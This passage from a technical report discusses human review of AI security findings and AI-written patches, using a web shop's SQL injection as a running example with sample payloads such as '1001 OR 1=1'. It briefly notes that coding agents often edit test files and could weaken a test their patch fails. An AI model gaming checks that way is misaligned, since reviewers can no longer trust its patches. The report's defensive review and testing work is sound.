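The finding is real, although its explanation describes a safe route. The export page calls the same function and passes it the text from the web address without converting it. A reviewer with a long queue may well reject the finding before checking that page. A rejection is correct only if every route is safe, because one unsafe route is enough to confirm the finding.

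The reviewer reverses the verdict based on the list of callers, so the screen should show that list before allowing a rejection. If the list is marked as possibly incomplete, the safety of the known callers isn't enough reason to reject the finding.

Other kinds of check need more scrutiny than a conversion to an integer. OWASP warns that validated data is not necessarily safe to insert into a query. A filter that removes quotation marks would not protect line 31, because the query doesn't put the number in quotation marks, so an attack doesn't need them. The reviewer must also check that the query receives the checked value. JavaScript's `parseInt` converts "1001 OR 1=1" to 1001 without raising an error. If a program calls it as a check and then passes the original text to the query, the attack succeeds.

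Settings can also block a route. Suppose the settings file in the repository switches the export page off, but the live shop switches it on. The reviewer has to go by the live shop. *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), published by the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, lists standard reasons for declaring a product unaffected by a known vulnerability. A built-in protection qualifies only if attackers can't get around it and users can't disable it. Switching off the export page doesn't meet that standard if a shop owner can switch it on with one setting.

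### What a proof of concept settles

Three lines of code give good reason to think the export page is vulnerable. A ten-minute test is still worthwhile, because something outside these lines could block the attack, such as a rule in the web framework that accepts only digits in an address.

The reviewer starts a copy of the shop with no connection to the live system and two invented orders, 1001 and 1002. As in Elastic's system, the isolation also guards against a stranger's test that is itself an attack. Requesting order 1001 from the export page should return one order. The reviewer then requests `1001 OR 1=1`, which turns the query into

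```sql
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = 1001 OR 1=1
```

Because `1=1` is always true, a vulnerable shop returns both orders. The request only reads data, so it can't damage anything. The same text can give very different evidence depending on where the test sends it.

| Test | Result | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Call `find_order` directly | Both orders | The function is unsafe, but an outsider may be unable to reach it. |
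| Request the order page | An error on line 10 | The conversion blocks this attack on this route. |
| Request the export page as an administrator | Both orders | An administrator can do this, but an ordinary customer may not be able to. |
| Request the export page as a new customer | Both orders | Anyone who can register can read other people's orders. |

A proof of concept shows that a fault occurs in the tested setup. The reviewer has to compare this setup with the deployed program, including the version, the settings and the attacker's starting access. Some tests never run the program. One reporter withdrew a claim about curl's handling of cookies after admitting that the attached test did not use curl's library.

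Even a faithful test doesn't show that a fault is a vulnerability. All 45 findings in curl's November batch came with reproducers, but the team accepted only five as vulnerabilities. Stenberg notes that AI systems tend to report problems that no user has ever run into.

A failed test is weaker evidence than a successful one. The severe flaw in curl's HTTP/2 uploads that Anthropic reported in September 2026 shows how many conditions a successful attack can require. Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* and related posts that the attacker needs an upload of about 135 kilobytes and a particular sequence of memory allocations, which differs between Linux distributions, versions of the standard C library, and applications that use curl. The attacker's payload also has to fit into about 23 bytes. Someone who tried the attack on an ordinary laptop would probably see a crash at most.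 Anthropic supplied a complete software image with its report, so curl's team could repeat the test under the same conditions.

How far a failure should lower the reviewer's estimate depends on how often the test would succeed against a real flaw. Let p be the chance that the finding is real before the test, and s the chance that the test triggers a real flaw. After a failure, the chance that the finding is real is

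p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

If p is 50% and s is 70%, a failed test lowers the chance that the flaw is real to about 23%. That is still far above 1.5%, the point at which a review is worth its cost in the earlier example. One failed test could lower the chance from 50% to below 1.5% only if the test triggered more than about 98.5% of real flaws. Repeating the test adds little if the same missing setting blocks it every time.

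A failed test is more informative if the reviewer checks that the test can succeed. In a scratch copy of the shop, the reviewer removes the conversion from line 10, so that the original text reaches the query, and repeats the request to the order page. If the shop still doesn't return both orders, the test is faulty and its first failure isn't evidence against the finding.

### GitHub's rule for outside reports

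Since May 2026, GitHub has required bug bounty reports to include a proof of concept that demonstrates real exploitation and concrete security impact, according to its *Raising the bar*. A report that only claims a flaw "could lead to" harm counts as incomplete. Reporters may use AI, but they must validate its output before submitting it and remain responsible for the report's accuracy. They must also check GitHub's list of ineligible findings, such as missing security headers without a demonstrated attack. GitHub closes reports in those categories as "Not Applicable", which can damage the reporter's standing on HackerOne.

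GitHub asks that the text contain only a short summary, steps to reproduce the problem with supporting evidence, and a statement of what an attacker can achieve. It complains that background and AI-generated filler make the finding hard to spot.

In July, GitHub set a limit of four initial submissions for reporters who have not yet built a sufficient record on HackerOne (*Next chapter*, 2026).

The rule makes the person reporting a flaw do the first test instead of GitHub's staff. That is reasonable for a programme that strangers can easily flood with reports. Neither post estimates how many real vulnerabilities the rule keeps out, and *Raising the bar* makes no exception for flaws that are hard to demonstrate. A company that scans its own code should be slower to adopt such a rule, because it has no outside reporter to build the test, and the rule discards findings if nobody else builds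 it.

### Flaws that are hard to demonstrate

Unlike a memory error, which may crash the program, an authorisation error usually leaves it running normally. In one example from curl's vulnerability data, an application logs in to one server and then reuses the same connection settings for a second. curl's library wrongly sends the second server the login header meant for the first. To see the fault, a tester has to run two servers and inspect what the second one receives.

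The order page also has a possible authorisation error. Line 10 stops SQL injection, but nothing in `order_page` or `find_order` checks who owns the order. The reviewer can test this with two invented customers, logging in as one and requesting the other's order. If the page displays it, the reviewer still needs a rule that forbids this, because the shop may deliberately let colleagues at one company see each other's orders. The screen should show who was logged in, who owned the record, and where the team has written down who may see it. If nobody has written it down, the product's owner has to decide. The reviewer should file this as a separate finding, because repairing the SQL injection would not fix it.

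A refused request shows only that the page protects this record from this user. The export page may still skip the check, or the order page may let the user change an order that it does not display.

Cryptographic errors can be even harder to demonstrate, because breaking a weak algorithm may take more computing time than any reviewer has. Some are easy to demonstrate. If a shop's password-reset codes are predictable, the reviewer can request a few and predict the next one. For most others, the reviewer has to argue from what the algorithm protects, what a published attack on it achieves, and whether an attacker can meet that attack's requirements. MD5, an old method for computing a file's fingerprint, is adequate for detecting accidental damage to a file but not deliberate tampering, because attackers can construct two different files with the same fingerprint.

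Unfounded claims are common here as well. *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, by Stenberg (bagder), lists 36 worthless reports, including one about a "broken or risky" algorithm and one about a timing attack. In a timing attack, the attacker guesses a secret and measures how long the program takes to reject each guess. A difference measured inside one computer doesn't show that anyone could detect it over the internet, so a reviewer should ask for measurements over a realistic connection. For both kinds of flaw, a reviewer who sees no proof of concept has reason to involve a specialist but shouldn't reject the report on that basis.

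### What the attacker gains

To judge the impact, the reviewer has to name an attacker, the access they start with, and what they gain from the attack. In the example, a newly registered customer who can open the export page gains access to everyone else's orders, which is enough to confirm the finding.

The answer would be less clear if only staff who are already allowed to read every order could open the export page, because reading orders through the flaw would gain them nothing. The reviewer should then check whether the shop's database account can also change records, which those staff might not be allowed to do.

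GitHub has published part of its threat model for this purpose. Under it, users are responsible for deciding which code to trust. GitHub therefore doesn't treat it as a failure of its security when someone downloads a malicious repository and a script in it runs, or when a user feeds hostile text to an AI tool. Reports of these cases are often technically accurate, so a reviewer can't settle them by reading code or running a test. Showing the relevant sentence of the threat model next to the finding would save the reviewer a search.

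Stenberg applies two further tests. If curl's documentation describes the behaviour, it probably isn't a vulnerability. Besides contrived attacks, he discounts failures that occur every time, because a developer would notice them at once. Both tests are sensible but fallible. Documentation can describe a dangerous behaviour that users don't know about. In that case, the team may have accepted a risk without showing that the finding was wrong.

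### Recording the verdict

Many review screens offer a button labelled "false positive" for everything the team doesn't intend to fix. Suppose a team clicks it 100 times. In 60 cases the model misread the code, in 25 an existing check blocks the attack, and in 15 the vulnerability is real but the team has accepted the risk. The records now label all 100 as false positives. A tool that learns from these verdicts will learn to suppress real findings similar to those 15, and nobody will remember to reconsider the accepted risks.

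The form should therefore ask for a reason. Most of the codes below have a counterpart in CISA's list, which helps if the team has to explain to customers why a flaw doesn't affect them.

| Reason code | What the reviewer records | Nearest CISA term |
|---|---|---|
| Cited code does not exist | The version and the searches | Vulnerable code not present |
| Code does not do what the finding claims | The line that contradicts the claim | Vulnerable code not present |
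| Nothing runs the code | How the reviewer looked for callers | Vulnerable code not in execute path |
| No attacker controls the input | The source of the data on each route | Vulnerable code cannot be controlled by adversary |
| An existing check blocks the attack | The check's file and line | Inline mitigations already exist |
| Bug without security impact | The attacker considered, and why they gain nothing | None |
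| Accepted risk | Who accepted it, why, and until when | None, because the product is affected |
| Duplicate | A link to the other finding | None |
| Unsure | The missing evidence and who could supply it | Under investigation |

CISA's scheme distinguishes flaws that attackers can't trigger because they don't control the input from flaws where they can influence the data but an existing check blocks the attack. The reminder job is in the first group, so it stops being safe if customers can ever choose their own order numbers. The order page is protected by a check, the conversion, and stops being safe if somebody removes it.

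DefectDojo, a program for tracking findings, records an existing check as "mitigated" and a missing component as "out of scope". It files CISA's other three reasons under "false positive", so a real flaw that attackers can't currently reach gets the same label as a scanner's mistake. DevGuard, another tracking program, presents a series of questions and allows a false-positive verdict only if one of CISA's reasons applies. Otherwise, the team has to fix the flaw or accept the risk.

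A rejection also needs to record what it depends on. Suppose the export page did not exist yet, so that rejecting the order finding was correct. The completed form could look like this:

> **Verdict:** Rejected  
> **Reason:** An existing check blocks the attack.  
> **Condition that failed:** "Nothing on the way makes the outsider's text harmless." Line 10 of `shop/orders.py` converts the order number to an integer.  
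> **Routes checked:** Order page, reminder job  
> **Version:** commit 7d20e5a  
> **Reopen if:** line 10 changes, or `find_order` gets another caller.

When a developer adds the export page a year later, the tool can reopen the finding automatically. Without the last line, the old rejection would hide a vulnerability that did not exist when the reviewer rejected the finding. DevGuard's documentation similarly warns that if someone removes a protection, the justification based on it "silently becomes false". People should be able to reopen a finding too. Stenberg says curl will reassess a verdict if someone objects with a convincing argument.

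Reviewers need an "unsure" verdict, because without it they must guess or leave the finding open with no explanation. Reviewers who choose it should have to state what evidence is missing, or it becomes the easiest way to clear a queue. For example, a reviewer might write "I don't know whether customers can open the export page," which the page's developer can answer in a minute.

### When to ask a second reviewer

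At Tencent, a second person examines every rejection. Whether this is worth doing depends on how often the first reviewer's rejections are wrong. With the same costs as before, a second review that always catches the mistake saves money if more than 1.5% of rejections are wrong. The reviewer in this report's first example exceeds that rate in the queues where 20% and 60% of findings are real, but not in the queue where 4% are. If a missed vulnerability costs $50,000, second reviews save money in all three queues.

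A team that can't afford to check every rejection should use a second reviewer when:

- the reviewer wants to reject a finding of high or critical severity;
- the rejection depends on an incomplete list of callers;
- the finding concerns cryptography or access rights and the reviewer is not a specialist;
- the reviewer wrote the code;
- the reviewer is still unsure when the time allowed for the finding runs out.

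The second reviewer should get the finding and the code, but should see the first reviewer's verdict and reasons only after recording their own verdict. If the two disagree, the form shows which condition they disagree about, and they can usually settle it by opening one file or running one test. For an accepted risk, another analyst can confirm that the vulnerability is real, but somebody responsible for the product has to decide whether to accept the risk.

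## Showing and reviewing a suggested fix

A reviewer who has confirmed the order finding knows that line 31 of `billing/orders.py` needs repair. Many tools propose the repair as a patch, a set of edits that a developer can apply to the code. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security* page, every finding comes with a recommended patch, and a person has to review and approve each patch.

### A change to merge and an explanation

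The team can merge a suggested patch if it removes the vulnerability and leaves everything else working. The reviewer can also read the patch as an explanation of the finding, because the changes show what problem it is meant to fix.

A patch that isn't worth merging can still show what the model identified as the flaw. Suppose the tool's patch for the order finding adds a check for digits to `order_page`. The check is redundant because line 10 already converts the order number to an integer. But it shows the reviewer within seconds that the model missed both line 10 and the export page, where the real flaw is. A patch that rewrites the query on line 31 would show that the model correctly identified the flaw in how the program builds the query.

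The reviewer can also compare the patch with the written explanation. If the explanation attributes the flaw to line 31 but the patch edits the page layout, at least one of them is wrong.

### Showing the patch before or after the verdict

A two-line fix is quicker to read than a three-paragraph explanation, and nearly all of SECGen's test participants said the suggested fix helped them understand the flaw. *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches* (Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci, 2024) reports that Facebook found developers fixed more warnings when its repair tool, Getafix, showed a suggested fix beside them. Those were warnings about ordinary programming errors, not security findings.

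Maintainers have another reason to want the patch immediately, because a correct one saves them much of the work of repairing the flaw. Wolf and Cochran argue this in the title of their account of GitHub and Microsoft's pilot, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. But this is the view of two companies that build such tools.

The argument for waiting is that a patch implies there is something to fix, so a reviewer who sees one may stop asking whether the finding is real and consider only whether the change looks acceptable. Even when the finding is false, the change often does look acceptable. If the export page did not exist, the extra digit check in `order_page` would still pass every test and break nothing, and a reviewer who approved it would have confirmed a false finding. Facebook's higher fix rate doesn't settle whether to wait, because it measures how often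 developers changed code, not how accurately they judged the warnings.

No published experiment appears to have compared showing the patch before the reviewer's first verdict with showing it after. For now, it seems sensible to hide the patch until the reviewer has recorded that verdict, with a button for anyone who needs it sooner. If the team has already reproduced the attack on its own machine, a tidy patch is much less likely to mislead the reviewer, so the tool can show it straight away. A report to an outside project should still include the patch, since the sender can't control the order in which the maintainer reads the report.

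### Can reviewers recognise a wrong patch?

Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci tested this with 72 master's students in computer science, 58% of whom had no experience finding vulnerabilities. The students reviewed seven known vulnerabilities from open-source Java projects, and a Visual Studio Code plugin showed them four or five candidate patches for each. The patches came from seven automatic repair tools, six for general bugs and one, SeqTrans, for security. All seven are older than today's coding agents.

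Every patch had passed the project's tests, so the students had to judge by reading. They rated each patch as correct, partially correct (it removed the vulnerability but might break something else) or wrong, and then chose one patch per vulnerability to adopt. Experts had rated the patches beforehand. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

| Experts' rating | Students said wrong | Students said partially correct | Students said correct |
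|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (7 patches) | 56% | 22% | 22% |
| Partially correct (10 patches) | 75% | 18% | 7% |
| Wrong (17 patches) | 67% | 23% | 10% |

In the study by Papotti and colleagues, students called most patches wrong whatever their quality. If we treat a rating of "correct" as acceptance, the students were poor at telling correct patches from wrong ones (d' is about 0.5) and strongly inclined to reject both (c is about 1.0). Papotti and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people recognise wrong patches more easily than correct ones and that code review can filter out the bad ones. (In their summary chart, students identified 43% of wrong patches, which doesn't match the counts.)

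When the students had to adopt a patch, they chose a wrong one in 281 of 511 cases (55%), a partially correct one in 81 and a correct one in 149. That overstates the danger, because three of the seven vulnerabilities came with no correct patch and the students could not reject every patch. For the other four, 51% of choices were correct, 18% partially correct and 31% wrong, compared with 36%, 34% and 30% if they had picked at random. The students did better than chance because they avoided partially correct patches, but they adopted wrong ones about as often as they would have by chance.

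About half of the wrong choices (140 of 281) were patches from SeqTrans, which had repaired only one of the seven vulnerabilities correctly. The students did not yet know that SeqTrans was a security tool. Papotti and colleagues suspect that its patches contained patterns that look like security code.

The researchers then told half of the students which tool specialised in security, and falsely told the other half that a general tool did. In both groups, more students adopted the patches from the tool described as the specialist, whether or not the patches were correct. Among students who were told the truth, 17 choices changed from a correct patch to a wrong one. Asking students to reconsider may itself have suggested that the label should matter. Still, there is little benefit in telling analysts on the review screen that a "security AI" wrote the patch.

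We know less about people who write a fix with an AI's help. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned experiment with 60 freelance developers. It will use hidden security tests to detect "fake fixes", which pass the visible tests but leave the flaw in place. In a pilot with eight PhD students, two of 16 fixes written without AI were fake, compared with none of 16 written with a small OpenAI model, a difference that is not statistically significant. Participants said they had trusted the assistant with little checking. A general warning is unlikely to make people check more. In an experiment the paper cites, 76 people used a version of ChatGPT that researchers had manipulated to recommend an insecure method, and warnings did not overcome their reliance on it.

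### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, had three Claude models repair 112 security-relevant bugs from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust. They checked each patch with the proof of concept, the project's existing tests, and the tests the project's developers had added with their own fix. The models never saw the tests added with the fix.

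| Model | Proof of concept no longer works | Existing tests pass | Developers' new tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

About a third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the proof of concept failed the developers' new tests. A patch can fail these tests even if it fixes the vulnerability. For example, PHP's `range` function, which produces a list of numbers, crashed when a program passed it a number and an empty list. A patch that rejects every argument of an unexpected type prevents the crash and passes all the old tests, but it also breaks `range(9.9, '0')`, a call with a number and a piece of text that PHP allows. Other failures may reflect a design choice on which competent developers could disagree.

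Showing the model the proof of concept helped it stop that specific attack more than it improved the patches overall. On the 62 Go bugs, the number of patches that stopped the attack rose from 43 to 59, but the number that passed the developers' tests rose only from 26 to 30.

*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026) measured more directly whether the vulnerability survives. One agent patched a program, and another then attacked the patched version through the same vulnerability. In 41% of runs across 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs, the attacker found a different working exploit after the patch had blocked the first one. The study also tested patches against a separate set of attacks that the projects' official fixes block. Patches that Claude Code wrote in a single pass blocked 78.1% of these attacks, and patches produced through repeated attack and repair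 blocked 84.7%.

Other studies report much worse results. In *Why LLMs Fail* (2026), 24.8% of security patches were fully correct, 51.4% failed on both security and function, and 10.3% worked normally but left the program insecure. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026), which covers applications built around language models, an average of 72.3% of patches passed either the security tests or the functional tests, but not both. The studies used different programs and definitions of success, so their figures can't be combined into one error rate.

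People also write incomplete fixes. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) lists vulnerabilities in the widely used Python packages PyYAML, Pillow and Django that exist because an earlier fix was incomplete.

### How often developers accept suggested fixes

Few figures show how often developers on real projects accept suggested fixes, and some come from the companies that built the tools. Facebook reported that developers accepted 42% of 250 Getafix suggestions unchanged, or 61% counting equivalent versions and lower-ranked suggestions. The number of vulnerabilities fixed after GitHub and Microsoft's pilot doesn't show how many maintainers used the suggested patch.

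*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) gives independent figures on pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge or decline. Of 675 security-related pull requests that AI agents had submitted by August 2025, maintainers had merged 52.4% and closed 32.4% without merging, and the rest were still open. Reasons for rejection included missing tests and inactivity, so the closed share doesn't measure how many patches were bad.

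The share of pull requests that maintainers merge doesn't measure how many are good, either. Rabbi and colleagues ran the scanner Semgrep on the code before and after each pull request, and 15.4% added at least one new alert. Maintainers merged many of these pull requests, and 17 alerts were for SQL injection. Nobody confirmed that the alerts were real.

### Four patches for the order query

Here are two patches a tool might suggest for line 31. The first doubles each single quotation mark ('), a standard way to stop an outsider's text from ending a quoted value early.

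```diff
 def find_order(number):
+    number = number.replace("'", "''")
     return db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = " + number)
```

The second is a parameterised query, which puts a placeholder in the query and sends the number to the database separately.

```diff
 def find_order(number):
-    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = " + number)
+    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = ?", (number,))
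```

Both patches look like security code, but only the second stops the attack. Doubling or removing quotation marks doesn't protect this unquoted number, because the attack text `1001 OR 1=1` contains none and reaches the database unchanged. The second patch makes the database treat any input as a value to compare with `id`, never as part of the command.

The table adds two plausible alternatives and a second attack, which uses SQL's `UNION` command to append all orders to the result.

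| Patch | `1001 OR 1=1` | `1001 UNION SELECT * FROM orders` | A future page that passes unchecked text to `find_order` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the quotation marks | Works | Works | Vulnerable |
| Reject text containing the word `OR` | Blocked | Works | Vulnerable |
| Convert the number to an integer in `export_page` | Blocked | Blocked | Vulnerable |
| Use a parameterised query | Blocked | Blocked | Safe |

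### Checking a patch before merging it

The reviewer should first repeat the proof of concept, which rules out the patch with the quotation marks. The attack is blocked if order 1002 stays out of the result, even if the page isn't empty. With the parameterised query, some databases will report an error for `1001 OR 1=1`, some will find nothing, and some will return order 1001 alone.

An attack also fails if the patch has broken the shop, so the reviewer needs to see an ordinary request for order 1001 succeed. Iranmanesh and colleagues treat build failures and timeouts as inconclusive for this reason. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) adds a useful step after the attack has worked on the old code and failed on the new. The tester removes the patch and checks that the attack works again. All 23 patches in that study passed, but the agents reported their own results and the researchers did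 not rerun the tests, so a team should run the test itself.

The patch that rejects `OR` passes this check, so the reviewer should also try an attack that the model did not have when it wrote the patch. Keyword filters are a realistic mistake. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* describes patches that checked SQL for particular words instead of restricting what the SQL could do.

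The reviewer should next run the project's existing tests. *SoK* (2025), a survey of automatic repair, points out that a failed attack can't show that everything else still works. The tests should be the versions from before the patch, since agents often edit test files. In one of Le and colleagues' cases, the agent rewrote an existing test for a good reason, but another agent could just as easily weaken a test that its patch fails.

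Passing the tests is still modest evidence that a patch is correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an audit of 877 patches for general bugs, all of which had passed a benchmark's tests. The projects' full test suites showed that 68 were wrong. Automatically generated tests found 260 that behaved differently from the developers' fixes. People examined 77 of those and judged 22 wrong and four correct, but could not decide about the other 51. If a patch changes what the export page does with an unknown order number, for example, the reviewer may have to ask the page's owner whether that matters.

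The third check covers related code paths. A patch can stop every repeated attack and still leave the flaw reachable by another route, according to *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026). Iranmanesh and colleagues give an example from plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. A malicious archive could write files outside the destination folder. In 2016 the developers added a check that each file's full path begins with that folder's path. If the folder is `/tmp/x/target`, this stops a file bound for `/tmp/x/secret`, but not one bound for `/tmp/x/target_EVIL`, which begins with the same characters. The developers fixed this more than nine years later by including the slash after the folder name in the comparison.

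In the web shop, the reviewer applies the patch and tries each caller on the list (the order page, the export page and the reminder job). A patch that only converts the number in `export_page` would pass this test but leave future callers exposed. The reviewer should also search for the same mistake elsewhere. Line 43 of `billing/invoices.py` builds its query in the same way, and the patch for orders doesn't fix it.

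Fourth, the patch should use the project's own routines. Several of DeepVulGuard's fixes worked but didn't do this. If the shop already has a function that runs parameterised queries and keeps customer data out of the logs, a direct call to the database would prevent injection but still be the wrong change. Searching for a similar query elsewhere in `billing` usually shows which routine the project uses.

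Finally, the patch should not change anything unrelated to the flaw. The patches in *The History Is the Detector* had a median of eight changed lines, and 21 of the 23 touched a single file. A 200-line patch for a one-line flaw therefore needs an explanation. Scanning the code before and after the patch, as Rabbi and colleagues did, can show whether the patch adds a new flaw.

### When the fix spans several files

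Some flaws need large patches. If 30 functions build queries by joining text, the fix may change 20 files. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) studied how developers want to review multi-file changes written by AI, though not security patches in particular.

The 17 participants, practitioners with experience of such reviews, listed 64 problems and gave 12 of their 17 "dangerous" votes to problems of trust. The AI presents every line with the same assurance, so reviewers can't tell which lines need the closest review. Seven participants returned to design a tool that shows an overview of the whole change, then a risk assessment for each file, and finally small pieces of code.

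The most useful idea for patches is to split them into chunks. A chunk is the smallest set of edits that the developer can apply together without breaking the build or the tests. If a patch for the order query also tidies the page layout, the layout edits form their own chunk, so the reviewer can reject them and keep the security fix.

Another proposal was to mark rarely changed lines as risky. This could draw attention to a patch that removes an old permission check, but an old line can also be trivial. The participants also wanted an AI "judge" to mark doubtful areas in red or yellow. Heander and colleagues warn that its verdicts have the same weakness as the code it judges, since a language model produces both.

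In a follow-up survey, 43 practitioners watched a video of the design. They rated the small-pieces view highest, at 3.91 out of 5, and 63% expected the tool to reduce their reviewing effort. Nobody reviewed code with it, so the study shows what developers would like but not whether they would catch more bad patches.

### Separate approval for the finding and the patch

A screen with a single "Accept fix" button forces the reviewer to answer two questions at once. There are four possible answers.

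| | Patch passes the checks | Patch fails a check |
|---|---|---|
| **Finding is real** | Merge the patch. | Keep the finding open and get another patch. |
| **Finding is false** | Close the finding. Merge the patch only if the code's owner wants it for another reason. | Close the finding and discard the patch. |

The top right cell is the dangerous one because the team could lose real bugs there. All 112 bugs in Le and colleagues' study were real, and 44 of the Opus 4.7 patches failed the developers' tests. If declining a patch also dismissed its finding, a careful reviewer who declined those 44 patches would have dismissed 44 real bugs. In the bottom left cell, the team's records would become inaccurate, because each harmless patch merged for a false finding would count as a confirmed vulnerability.

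Different people may also make the two decisions. A security analyst can confirm that customers can read each other's orders, while the developer who owns `billing` is better placed to judge the fix. The deadlines can differ too. Once the analyst has confirmed the finding, the team can switch off the export page within minutes and take a day over the fix.

Merging the patch should not close the finding either, because the live shop stays vulnerable until the next release. Claude Security marks a finding as fixed once the fix ships. It would be safer still to repeat the proof of concept on a copy of the released version before marking the finding as fixed.

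For the order finding, the patch could have its own panel that opens after the reviewer confirms the vulnerability. The test results are invented.

> **Finding:** Confirmed. SQL injection, `billing/orders.py`, line 31  
> **Suggested patch:** Sends the order number to the database separately. Changes one line in one file.
>
> | Check | Result |
> |---|---|
> | Attack before the patch, with it, and after removing it | Works, blocked, works |
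> | Second attack, which the model had not seen | Blocked |
> | Existing tests, in their original version | 212 of 212 pass |
> | Order page, export page and reminder job | Normal requests succeed |
> | Same pattern elsewhere | `billing/invoices.py`, line 43 |
> | Project's own query function | None found in `billing` |
>
> *Approve the patch* · *Reject the patch and keep the finding open*

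## Measuring reviewers' errors and testing the interface

A review tool can log every verdict, how long it took and whether the reviewer approved the patch. These logs don't show whether the verdicts were right, so every number in them can improve even when the interface causes more errors.

### Why ordinary logs mislead

The table adds invented times and ratings to the earlier example, in which an explanation panel doubled the number of false confirmations in a queue of 1,000 findings.

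| | Before | With the panel | Visible in the logs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings confirmed | 30% | 43% | Yes |
| Minutes per finding | 30 | 20 | Yes |
| Reviewers' rating of the tool, out of 5 | 3.4 | 4.1 | Yes |
| False findings confirmed | 120 | 240 | No |

A manager who sees only the first three rows will keep the panel.

The phishing trial shows a similar gap with real analysts. According to Bono, analysts with Microsoft's agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. But when the agent wrongly labeled malicious emails harmless, they missed far more of them than the control group did. The speed figure comes mostly from emails the agent classified correctly.

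Reviews can take longer because reviewers are doing useful checks. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes randomised trials at Meta in which reviewers took longer when they were shown AI-written patches. Engineers explained that they felt obliged to check each patch. Meta then collapsed the patches for reviewers and showed them only to the code's author, and the delay disappeared. That may suit ordinary code changes, but a security team may want to keep the second person's check, even though it takes extra time.

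Acceptance can also be temporary. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study in which developers accepted AI suggestions easily but kept only 52% of them.

Verdicts from daily work can't establish the AI's accuracy either. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study of an AI companion in a security operations centre, acknowledges that its analysts had read the companion's reasoning before reaching a verdict. The analysts also chose which alerts to bring to the companion, so those alerts were not a random sample of the queue.

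### Where to get known answers

To count reviewers' errors, a team needs findings whose correct verdict it knows independently of the reviewer's judgement. It can mix these into the review queue. A real one can be a vulnerability that the team fixed long ago, shown with the old code, and a false one can be a finding that specialists rejected after careful tests. Reviewers should know that the queue contains test findings, but not which ones they are. If a reviewer confirms a test finding, the tool has to intercept it before a developer starts to repair it.

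The measured error rate depends heavily on which findings the team seeds. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI reviewers looked for one planted bug in each of several Python functions. Their detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how much specialist knowledge the function required. The same may hold for people, so a score on seeded SQL injections doesn't show how well a reviewer judges authorisation errors. Seeding also changes the base rate. If a queue of 1,000 findings contains 40 real ones, adding 40 seeded real findings raises the share of real findings from 4% to nearly 8%.

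Vulnerable code and its patched version provide a real finding and a false one that look almost the same, so a reviewer who judges by the code's general appearance will do no better than chance. However, in every false finding produced this way, a fix blocks the attack, while ordinary queues also contain false findings about unreachable code and documented behaviour. Some patches are incomplete, as in plexus-utils, so a finding labelled false can be real. Each reviewer should see only one version of a pair, and well-known vulnerabilities are unsuitable because reviewers may recognise them.

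Blind second review lets the team measure errors on its own findings, but it doesn't detect mistakes that both reviewers make. Suppose the first reviewer wrongly rejects 20 of 200 real findings, and a colleague reviews all the rejections. If she also misses 10%, independently of the first reviewer, she will recover 18 of the 20. If the same findings mislead them both and she misses half, she will recover only ten, and the team will estimate a false-rejection rate of about 5% when the true rate is 10%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites laboratory work in which a second searcher tended to miss the same targets as the first. A persuasive AI explanation could mislead both reviewers, so the second should see only the code and the finding's type and location.

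Exploits and fixes can reveal past false rejections, but they arrive late and cover only flaws that somebody eventually found, which probably favours flaws that are easy to find. Hindsight also makes some reasonable errors look careless. Doctors face the same problem when they diagnose breast cancer in a patient whose earlier mammogram (breast X-ray) was judged clear. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* reports that up to half of these cancers show something on the earlier image, but the signs range from harmless-looking details to obvious tumours. When a rejected security finding turns out to be real, a colleague who doesn't know the outcome should judge the old evidence, mixed in with other old findings.

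### Airport screening as a precedent

Airports have used seeding for years. A threat image projection system inserts a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The screener should flag the threat and is then told that it was artificial. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the artificial threats. At many airports under EU rules, screeners whose detection rate falls too low must complete training and pass a test before they resume work.

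This rate counts only detected threats, so a screener who flagged every bag would score 100%. A security team that copies the method therefore has to seed false findings as well as real ones.

Artificial threats can also look unrealistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images, and 34% showed an unrealistic placement or scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the system projected the threat onto loose items in a tray and 8% when it used a bag. Screeners could reveal the threat's position while rating, so these figures don't show that they would recognise a third of the fakes at work. But it is worth checking whether seeded findings have the same problem, by asking a few reviewers afterwards which ones they suspected. In code review, an old commit date or an unusually tidy explanation could reveal that a finding was seeded.

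Seeding may improve detection as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, by Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), students searched for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. They found more of the real targets when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that each contained a target. The benefit depended on how closely the extra targets resembled the real ones. In a simulated cancer-screening task, however, Chen and Howe found that extra targets mainly made people more willing to report a tumour, with no convincing gain in d' over having two people check each image. A security team can use seeds to measure reviewers' errors without assuming that seeds reduce those errors.

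### Are rare targets easier to miss?

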